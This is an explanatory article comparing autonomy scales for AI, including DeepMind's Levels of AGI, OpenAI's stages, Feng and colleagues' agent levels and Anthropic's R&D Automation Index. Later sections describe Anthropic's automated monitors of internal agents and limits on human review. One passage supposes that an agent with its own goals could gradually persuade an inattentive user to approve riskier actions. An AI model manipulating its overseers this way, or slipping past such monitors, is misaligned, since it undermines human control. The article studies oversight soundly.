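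Morris and colleagues kept the autonomy levels in a separate table from the AGI levels because of how they define AGI. One of the nine earlier definitions they reviewed, from OpenAI's charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They objected that people may have legal or ethical reasons not to let a system do valuable work it is capable of. They decided that a system should qualify by what it can demonstrably do, whether or not anyone deploys it. Autonomy depends on how people deploy a system, so it can't be part of that rating.

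### Performance and generality

The first table ranks the performance of narrow and general systems separately, each on six levels. Narrow systems perform a clearly defined set of tasks, while general systems perform a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

| Performance | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
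| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso, renamed Exceptional in 2025 | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

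The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with the writing of people who can write English. The example ratings are estimates, because Morris and colleagues offered no benchmark. They did not specify which tasks a general system must perform or what share it must pass, though they expected the share to be very high.

"Levels of AGI" also warns that a system may perform worse in use than its rating suggests. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because DALL-E 2 draws better than most people. In practice it might be only Competent, because most users find it hard to write prompts that get the best out of it.

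### From no AI to AI as an agent

The second table describes six ways for people and AI to work together. Its fourth column, as paraphrased here, gives the capability at which Morris and colleagues thought each arrangement would likely succeed.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Examples | Likely with | Risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching on paper, typing in a text editor | No AI | None beyond existing ones |
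| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates routine parts of it | Using a search engine or grammar checker | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skill, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it | Summarising documents, generating code | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
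| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program, socialising with an AI character | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as a person, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the human guides it or does subtasks | Using AI for scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Expert AGI | Widespread ennui, mass job losses, a weaker belief that humans are exceptional |
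| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | AI personal assistants, which the authors thought were not yet feasible | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

The levels differ mainly in who takes the initiative. A programmer who asks an AI consultant for a function decides when to ask and what to do with the answer. With a collaborator, either side can propose the next step. At level 4 the AI usually proposes it and the person responds, and at level 5 the AI can continue working without a response.

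The protein-folding example fits this order badly. A biologist who submits a protein's amino-acid sequence and gets back a predicted structure has asked the system for one piece of work, which sounds like consulting. Morris and colleagues may have had in mind a research project that an AI leads, but the example suggests that strong performance can raise a system's autonomy rating even when the person keeps the initiative. "Expert" is also a level of performance in one table and a level of autonomy in the other, which encourages the same confusion.

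Morris and colleagues also assume that a Level 5 agent behaves as people intend without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. An assistant that worked unsupervised for a week and spent its user's savings would be very independent but would not fit that description. Yet one of the two risks the paper lists for Level 5 is misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its users did not intend. The description is easier to understand as an account of a successful agent than as a rule for classifying every agent.

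Some of the listed risks are familiar from human factors research. Bainbridge had explained how operators lose skills they no longer use, and over-trust is close to what Parasuraman and colleagues called complacency. Other risks, such as mass job losses, affect society as a whole and would not show up in a simulator trial with one operator.

### How capability and autonomy connect

Morris and colleagues write that greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy levels. They predict both when each level becomes possible and when people are likely to deploy and adopt it successfully. For example, they considered collaboration possible with an Emerging AGI but likely only with a Competent AGI or an Expert narrow system. Narrow systems generally need a higher rating because general systems perform unevenly across tasks. An Emerging AGI may already perform at the Competent or Expert level on some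 tasks, and people can give it more independence on those.

Within those limits, people decide how much autonomy to allow. Morris and colleagues state that the highest level a model can support is not necessarily the right one. They point out that even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, someone might want a manual car to teach a learner, hold a driving test, enjoy the drive or travel in weather that stops the sensors from working.

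Human factors researchers had also treated the level as a design choice, but they based the choice on different evidence. Parasuraman and colleagues, for example, wanted designers to test candidate levels on people. Morris and colleagues ask designers and users to balance several considerations, including safety, but provide no such procedure. A team deciding between using AI as a consultant or a collaborator could use the second table to identify risks to consider, but not to find out which arrangement helps people catch the model's mistakes.

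"Unlocking" also restricts autonomy less than the word suggests. A company can give a poor model full autonomy, and very simple devices can act alone, like the logic that silences an aircraft's fire bell during take-off. The second table lists only general systems under full autonomy, so the entry fits a general assistant but not every machine that operates without people. Morris and colleagues say elsewhere that a fully self-driving car would probably be a narrow system at performance level 4 or 5, which means it would be fully autonomous in traffic without being an AGI.

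### One model in three roles

As an illustration, suppose that a grocer uses a general model with a Competent rating. At forecasting weekly sales, it does better than 60 percent of experienced stock planners. It can always read the sales records and reach the supplier's ordering site, and the manager can give it any of three roles:

- **Tool:** The manager estimates demand and decides what to buy. The model converts her quantities into cartons and fills in the form.
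- **Consultant:** She asks the model what to buy. It forecasts demand and drafts an order, which she checks and sends.
- **Agent:** The model forecasts demand, places the order and pays every night. It contacts her only if something seems unusual.

Suppose the model mistakes a one-day promotion for a lasting rise in sales and forecasts that the shop needs 400 cartons of yogurt instead of 40. If the model is only a tool, its forecast never enters the order. If it is a consultant, the manager can correct the draft, as long as she remembers what the shop normally sells and doesn't approve the number out of habit. If it is an agent, the shop receives 400 cartons. The model forecasts equally well in all three cases, but the same mistake has different consequences.

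Morris and colleagues predict that a Competent AGI is likely to succeed as a collaborator, but that full autonomy will require an Exceptional one. Despite this prediction, a manager can still let a Competent model order stock by itself. If a far better model later becomes available, she can also use it only as a consultant, perhaps to stay familiar with her stock.

The comparison works only if the tools stay the same. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, and acknowledge that its measured intelligence then depends on the software around the model. If the agent could read the sales records and the consultant could not, the agent would probably forecast better, so changing the role would also change the capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) keeps the model, tools and surroundings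 constant in its running example while the user's role changes.

### Links to J3016 and to human factors research

Morris and colleagues cite the 2021 edition of SAE J3016 and present its driving levels as a precedent for their sixth principle, defining stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint. They also number their autonomy levels from 0 to 5, but they did not adopt the questions that separate the SAE levels, such as who watches the road and who deals with a failure. The abstract of the conference version, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), no longer mentions driving, but the text of the 2025 revision still includes the comparison with self-driving cars.

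The reference list also links the framework to the 1978 scale, through a conference paper that Sheridan and Verplank wrote with Brooks under nearly the same title as their report. The paper is listed under a conference on manual control connected with NASA's Ames Research Center, which may help explain why some later authors associate the scale with NASA. The list also includes the four-stage paper of 2000 and a 2005 review of human-automation interaction by Sheridan and Parasuraman.

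Morris and colleagues cite these works mainly to distinguish their own approach. They call the earlier taxonomies computer-centric for ranking how much control a designer gives up to the computer, whereas the new levels describe a style of interaction. This criticism applies more to the condensed ten-item list than to the original 1978 table, which had a column for what the human did.

*Levels of AGI* also cites Shneiderman's argument that high automation and high human control can coexist, and calls it compatible with the framework. But its autonomy table has a single scale, from the human doing everything to the AI doing everything. A surgical robot that does much of the physical work under a surgeon's close control has no obvious place on it. At level 1 the human has full control but the AI handles only routine parts of the work, and at the higher levels the AI gains initiative that the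 surgeon never gives up.

The experiments on intermediate levels had much less visible influence on the framework. The reference list omits Bainbridge's paper, Endsley and Kaber's studies, and the 2014 meta-analysis. *Levels of AGI* (2024), a short summary of the framework, lists Morris as director of human-AI interaction research, and she and her co-authors may have known some of these results, perhaps from the 2005 review. Still, the second table lists risks without covering how well a person at each level would notice a failure and take over.

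### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI presented its own scale to employees on 9 July 2024 and planned to share it with investors, according to PYMNTS, a business news site that cited Bloomberg. The descriptions below combine the company document's wording, as given in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), with details from Quartz. The last column is an interpretation.

| Stage | Description | What it mainly ranks |
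|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI that can hold a conversation | Capability |
| 2: Reasoners | AI that solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools | Capability |
| 3: Agents | AI that takes actions for a user over several days | Independence |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Capability |
| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | Both |

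OpenAI placed itself at the first stage in July 2024 and thought it was close to the second.

The scale changes what it ranks partway up, much as the Air Force scale did when it moved from independence to capability. The grocer's model could reach the third stage when the manager lets it order by itself for several days, even if its forecasts don't improve. A model that helps chemists invent a drug, but only when they ask it a question, fits the description of the fourth stage but not the third.

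When OpenAI announces a new stage on its scale, outsiders can't tell whether it has built a more capable model or given an existing one more freedom. The scale also makes independence a mark of progress, whereas Morris and colleagues treat it as something to decide for each use. A single scale could still be a convenient summary if OpenAI wanted a simple way to track its own progress and expected its systems to gain these abilities in roughly this order.

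Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI appears on the scale. The definition in OpenAI's charter doesn't settle this, because a system might outperform people at most jobs and still be unable to coordinate those jobs as an organization does. AGI could therefore arrive before the last stage.

### Criticism and later versions

In *Import AI 348*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark (2023) welcomed the DeepMind framework soon after its publication. He hoped policymakers who needed a definition of AGI could refer to it, since it compares systems with human performance, which people can measure.

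*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, says the framework states exactly what role autonomy plays. But it rates the percentiles as only partly specified and notes that there is no established procedure for changing the levels. Benchmark selection, system certification and any future revision all remain tied to Google DeepMind, whose own systems the scale would rank.

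Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed several levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, they objected that Morris and colleagues classify systems only as narrow or general. For example, a model that writes and programs well but fails at spatial reasoning is not narrow, but it may not be general either.

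The autonomy table has had less influence than the capability table in several later works. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the framework with the SAE levels but names only performance and generality as the characteristics it ranks. Two other works put independence back into a ranking of capability:

- *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) defines three levels, inspired by Morris and colleagues. A system reaches the highest when it can improve itself towards a goal without any human intervention.
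- *OS-MAP* (2025), a test for agents that operate computers, uses performance and generality as its two axes. It defines performance as how far an agent can work without human intervention.

Under the *OS-MAP* definition, an agent that could finish a task alone but is designed to ask for approval might look less capable than it is. A test can avoid this by scoring how well the agent does the work separately from how often it has to involve a person.

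The September 2025 revision of *Levels of AGI* kept both tables and changed "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". It still listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked. That judgment is about successful and aligned deployment, so people could already have been deploying agents.

A larger change came in March 2026, when Google DeepMind published the framework by Burnell and colleagues. Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both papers, and the new one describes the Levels of AGI as a first step. The new framework replaces the single performance rating with a profile of ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and attention. Researchers would test each faculty with tasks the system has not seen before, give the same tasks to people, and calculate what share of those people the system outperforms.

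The comparison group also changed, from adults skilled at a particular task to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system could therefore rank higher in the new framework without improving. For example, a system that writes legal contracts better than 95 percent of the new sample but only 40 percent of lawyers would be above the 90th percentile under the new definition, though it was below the 50th under the old one.

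A profile also shows the score for each ability, which a total would hide. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) had proposed a single score from ten equally weighted abilities, with 100 percent meaning AGI. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory would score 90 percent, but a profile would show the zero for memory.

The 2026 framework does not include autonomy among its ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say developers must also study what a system tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks, and test it in the setting where people will use it. The grocer could learn from their profile how well the model reasons about sales, but she would still need a trial in the shop to decide whether it should place the orders.

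## Autonomy levels for AI agents in 2025 and 2026

An AI agent may work for hours on one request, and its developer has to decide when it should stop and involve the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, ranks agents by that decision. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without involving the user.

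### Five roles for the user

Each level is named after the user's role and requires the developer to provide certain controls. The examples are products and research systems as they stood in June 2025.

| Level and user's role | Who does what | Required controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps when she calls on it or approves its suggestion | A call or an approval before the agent acts | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
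| 2: Collaborator | Both plan, and each works on some of the tasks | Ways to hand over control in either direction, and a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3: Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | A way to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4: Approver | The agent does the work and involves the user only when something blocks it or an action has serious consequences | Requests for approval, under conditions the user can set | Devin, Manus |
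| 5: Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

"Consultant" here means a person whom the agent consults, but in the Levels of AGI framework it means an AI that a person consults.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

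*Defining AI Agents* states that nobody yet operates fully autonomous agents, but it puts two systems at level 5. Both claims can be true if level 5 only describes a design in which the user cannot step in, because an experimental program can have that design without doing a job that anyone depends on. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed test environments and for material so complex that a user's corrections would add errors.

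### One bug at five levels

Suppose a public library's website emails some borrowers an overdue notice too early, and a programmer asks an agent to fix the bug. The model and its tools are the same at every autonomy level.

- **Operator:** The programmer looks for the cause herself. She asks the agent to explain a function that compares dates, and she accepts or ignores the lines of code it suggests as she types.
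- **Collaborator:** The agent drafts a plan and the programmer edits it. She takes the date calculation and leaves the tests to the agent. Each can see the other's changes, and she can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Consultant:** The agent plans the repair and does most of it. It asks her whether a book becomes overdue when the library closes or at midnight. She can request changes but may not be able to edit the work directly.
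- **Approver:** The agent finds the cause, assumes that books become overdue at midnight, and writes and tests the repair. It contacts her once, for permission to put the repair on the live website.
- **Observer:** The agent does all this and updates the website too. She can read the log or switch the agent off.

Suppose that books actually become overdue at closing time. At level 3, the agent's question reveals this before it writes any code. At level 4, the programmer receives a repair that has passed its tests, but the agent based both the repair and the tests on the same wrong assumption. She can still refuse the repair, but she has to find the assumption first. Feng and colleagues describe a similar difference in their example of a research report. The level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, while a level 3 agent might ask her what the report is for.

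### The nearest levels of 1978

Feng and colleagues don't compare their levels with the 1978 scale, so the following comparison is an interpretation.

| User's role | Nearest 1978 level | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1 when she hands over a step, 3 when the agent suggests one, 5 when it carries out a suggestion she accepts | One role covers several kinds of decision |
| Collaborator | None | Two parties work on different parts at once, and either can take over from the other |
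| Consultant | 5, for the overall plan | The agent asks the person for knowledge, but in the 1978 table only the person makes requests |
| Approver | 5 for updating the website, 7 for the choices before it | The person never gets to approve the choice that caused the mistake |
| Observer | 8 | She can stop the agent altogether but can't veto a single action |

The observer doesn't match level 10, where the computer decides whether to do the job at all, because the programmer asked for the repair.

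Three of the five roles include the kind of approval that defines level 5 of the 1978 scale. An operator may approve dozens of small steps in her own plan, while an approver may accept one large step in a plan she has barely seen. The newer scale therefore ranks roles more by how much of the planning the user does and how many decisions reach her than by her authority over any one decision. It also has only one dimension, although a collaborator can combine high automation with high control, as Shneiderman wanted.

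### What the essay cites

The essay's 44 references include the conference version of the Levels of AGI paper, by Morris and colleagues, and a 2024 taxonomy of robot autonomy. They don't include the 1978 scale, the four-stage model, Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, SAE J3016 or any of the experiments on intermediate levels. The Levels of AGI paper cites Sheridan's work, and this is the essay's only documented link to that work through the scales covered here.

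Feng and colleagues list as open several problems that human factors researchers had already studied. They ask how a user can take over smoothly from a level 2 agent, and how to keep a level 4 user from approving requests without reading them. Parasuraman and colleagues had made complacency a criterion for evaluating automation designs 25 years earlier. Feng and colleagues add that an agent with goals of its own could exploit an inattentive user and gradually persuade her to approve riskier actions, a possibility the older experiments didn't cover.

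The later *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that an organisation builds for itself, adopts the five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. It explicitly connects them to the older scales in a short history that cites Sheridan and Verplank, the four-stage model, J3016 and the Levels of AGI, but omits the experiments.

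### Certificates and assisted tests

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with a written case that it behaves at a certain level and no higher, and the certifier would run private tests. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, tools and setting. A developer who gave a certified document editor access to a database, for example, would have to renew the certificate.

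A certificate would limit how independently an agent acts, but not necessarily how much harm it can do. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that needs a user to click "approve" first. If the approval is easy to get, the two are about equally risky.

Their definition of a user creates another difficulty because it includes other AIs. In one of their examples, a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialised agent and so becomes that agent's user. A level 1 agent always waits for its operator, but if the operator is a level 5 agent, there may be no person involved. A certificate would therefore have to specify who the user is before it could show how much control a person keeps.

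To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest what they call an assisted evaluation:

1. Choose a required success rate and run the agent on a set of tasks without a user. If it reaches the rate, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, add a user who only approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4.
3. If it still falls short, let the user give advice, as at level 3, and keep increasing the help until the agent succeeds.
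4. Assign the level from a record of the help it needed.

This procedure partly measures capability, which the essay set out to separate from autonomy. Suppose the required success rate is 80 percent, and an agent can ask for help but doesn't have to. On simple bugs it succeeds alone 85 percent of the time, which puts it at level 5. On harder bugs it succeeds 60 percent of the time alone, 70 percent with approvals and 82 percent with advice, which puts it at level 3. The agent's design is the same in both tests. A certifier could raise the level by choosing easier tasks or lower it by requiring a higher success rate.

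### Reading the program instead of watching the agent

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues score an agent's orchestration code, the program that calls the model and connects it to its tools. They assess two attributes, the agent's impact and how much oversight people have of it. For example, an inspector might check whether the program can delete files and whether it waits for a person's approval before doing so. They demonstrate the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents.

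Inspecting an agent's code avoids the cost and danger of running it on a task. But Feng and colleagues point out that it doesn't capture how the user and the agent interact. In the library example, the code could show that the agent has to ask before it updates the website, but not whether the programmer reads the repair. The abstract by Cihon and colleagues doesn't mention any scale from human factors or driving.

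*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Hugging Face, instead ranks systems by how much control the model has over the flow of the program. For example, the model has no control over what happens next in a program that always translates a document and then files it. It has a good deal of control if it decides whether to translate, search for more documents or stop. A model with this kind of control isn't necessarily independent of people, because it could choose every step and still have to wait for approval each time.

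### The scale behind Anthropic's index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, wanted to know how much of AI research is already done by AI systems. Economists usually study such questions with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore lists more than sixty tasks specific to AI companies and rates each from 0 to 5.

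Anthropic later used the same scale and calls the levels AL0 to AL5. The table paraphrases Epoch AI's definitions. The last column illustrates them with one job from Epoch AI's list, watching over a training run (the long computation that produces a model).

| Level | Definition | Watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: Not used | The AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the charts herself |
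| AL1: Marginal | The AI is sometimes convenient but doesn't change how the work is done | She asks it what an error message means |
| AL2: Assists | The AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while the human mostly drives and reviews everything | It writes a script that plots the readings she wants |
| AL3: Collaborates | The AI does large parts under close direction, while the human makes the decisions and joins the parts together | It investigates a fault as she directs, and she chooses the remedy |
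| AL4: Leads | The AI does most of the task from a general request, while the human supervises, corrects its course and approves the results | She asks it to keep the run healthy, and it diagnoses faults and prepares remedies for her approval |
| AL5: Autonomous | The AI does the task with little or no human involvement | It notices faults, repairs them and restarts the run |

The lower levels differ mainly in how useful the AI is, and the upper ones in who directs the work. The AI takes over most of the choices between AL3 and AL4, close to the boundary where Onnasch and colleagues thought automation begins to harm recovery. Epoch AI doesn't mention that finding, or any human factors or driving scale, in its post.

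AL4 could also include both an agent that stops for approval at every important step and one that delivers only a finished result, since a person supervises and approves the work in both cases. Feng and colleagues would put these agents at different levels if the first also consulted its user about the plan. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and suggests that other researchers develop better ways to make them.

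### What it means that Claude "leads" 26 percent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a prototype R&D Automation Index on 17 September 2026. The index is one of three sets of figures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two measure how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power.

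Anthropic built the index by examining internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The company reported that Claude worked at AL4 for 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so more than 64 percent was at AL3, where people still make the decisions.

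The 26 percent therefore refers to work in which Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. It doesn't mean that Claude did a quarter of the research unaided, or that the research went 26 percent faster. If people take a long time to check the results, a company could move many tasks to AL4 without finishing them sooner.

Anthropic reported a share instead of an average level, so the result doesn't depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. But when many tasks lie just below the boundary, a small change in practice can make the share jump. For example, a large amount of work might move from AL3 to AL4 if engineers who used to approve a plan and then its result began to approve only the result. The share also depends on whether work is counted by task or by hours, because ten brief repairs outnumber one month-long experiment but take less time.

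Anthropic notes that Claude models made the ratings. A model can read far more records than a team of people could, but it may share the blind spots of the model whose work it is rating. The records may also mislead it. If an engineer thinks about a problem over lunch and then types one sentence to an agent, the record shows a general request followed by a great deal of work from Claude, and a reader could easily conclude that Claude led. Having employees rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings would show how often they and the model disagree.

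According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these.

The definition of the top level also seems to have become stricter. Epoch AI's AL5 allows a little human involvement in a task. According to Mint, Anthropic's version requires the AI to identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with no human involvement. An agent that fixes a known fault at an engineer's request, with no further human involvement, might reach AL5 under Epoch AI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

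Outsiders have limited means of checking how much AI contributes to this research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used internal evidence to study a related question, how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not necessarily have settled how much AI speeds up the research.

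### Thirty thousand agents and fifty transcripts

Anthropic's figures on oversight describe far more automation per person than any of the earlier experiments. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint describes two automated monitoring systems. One checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Since the agents made more than a billion decisions that month, it must have blocked over 21,000 of them.

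The other system reviews transcripts of what agents did, after the event. It flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People therefore see about one in every one to two million transcripts through this system. Employees also look at the work of their own agents, so the total amount of human checking is higher.

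A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything harmful or that the monitor often misses harmful actions. Testers could distinguish the two by planting a known number of harmful actions and counting how many get through.

### What studies of users measured

As agents do more work, employees have less time to check each hour of it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. The ratio was 19 to one in the research departments, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. An employee who only reviewed agent work would have ten minutes for each hour of it at the first ratio and about three minutes at the second.

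Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to follow. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that Claude spends about 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for human input. Employees may spend part of that time reading carefully, but they may also be in a meeting or busy with another agent.

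The study drew on company records, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. One part compared the output of 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with that of 74 who didn't. Those who adopted agents then produced much more code. Because this part compared using agents with not using them, it can't show whether engineers understand their code better as collaborators than as approvers. The engineers also weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so those who adopted agents may have differed in other ways that affected their output.

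Shibu (2025) reports in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* that an earlier Anthropic study surveyed 132 engineers and interviewed 53 in depth. The engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20 percent of their work, mostly tedious tasks. Many worried about losing the skills they needed to write and criticise code, skills that an approver also uses to judge an agent's repair. This worry matches Bainbridge's argument about operators who only monitor, but a survey can't establish whether the engineers had become worse at finding mistakes.

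Much larger samples are possible outside the company. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Researchers could use records like these to measure how often people accept an agent's requests, but the rate would be hard to interpret without knowing which requests were wrong. A user who approves 99 requests out of 100 may be careless, or her agent may have been right 99 times.

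None of these figures comes from comparing autonomy levels within one task, as Endsley and Kaber did with their boxes. Feng and colleagues' running example is nearly a design for such a comparison, since only the user's role changes in it. An experimenter could have programmers work on the library bug in each of the five roles, have the agent make the same wrong assumption about closing time, and record who notices it. The experimenter could then ask them to explain the repair and make a further change by hand.

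### How agent work differs from the laboratory tasks

The students in Endsley and Kaber's study worked with one automated system for ten minutes at a time. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Practice could make these users better at spotting an agent's typical mistakes, but working for a long time with an agent that is usually right could also make them check its work less.

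The failures also differ. In the box task, the automation stopped and the student had to do its work. An agent that misunderstands a library's rules keeps working and produces code that looks finished. The closest case among the earlier experiments is the air traffic task of Griffiths and colleagues, where the automation missed some conflicts without warning. But the student could see both aircraft on the screen, while the programmer may have to read hundreds of lines to find the one with the mistake, and other agents may be waiting for her.

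She usually has more time to respond than a pilot or a controller. If she discovers the mistake the next morning, she can often restore the old version of the program. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and much software work meets that condition. But some actions can't be reversed, such as emails the library may have sent to a thousand borrowers before she discovers the mistake.

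An agent's design may also prevent its user from taking over, whereas the SUPERMAN arm allowed its operator to do so. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, a level 3 agent may give its user no direct way to take over, and a level 5 agent offers only an off switch. Return-to-manual performance then depends on whether the programmer can continue half-finished work that she neither planned nor wrote.
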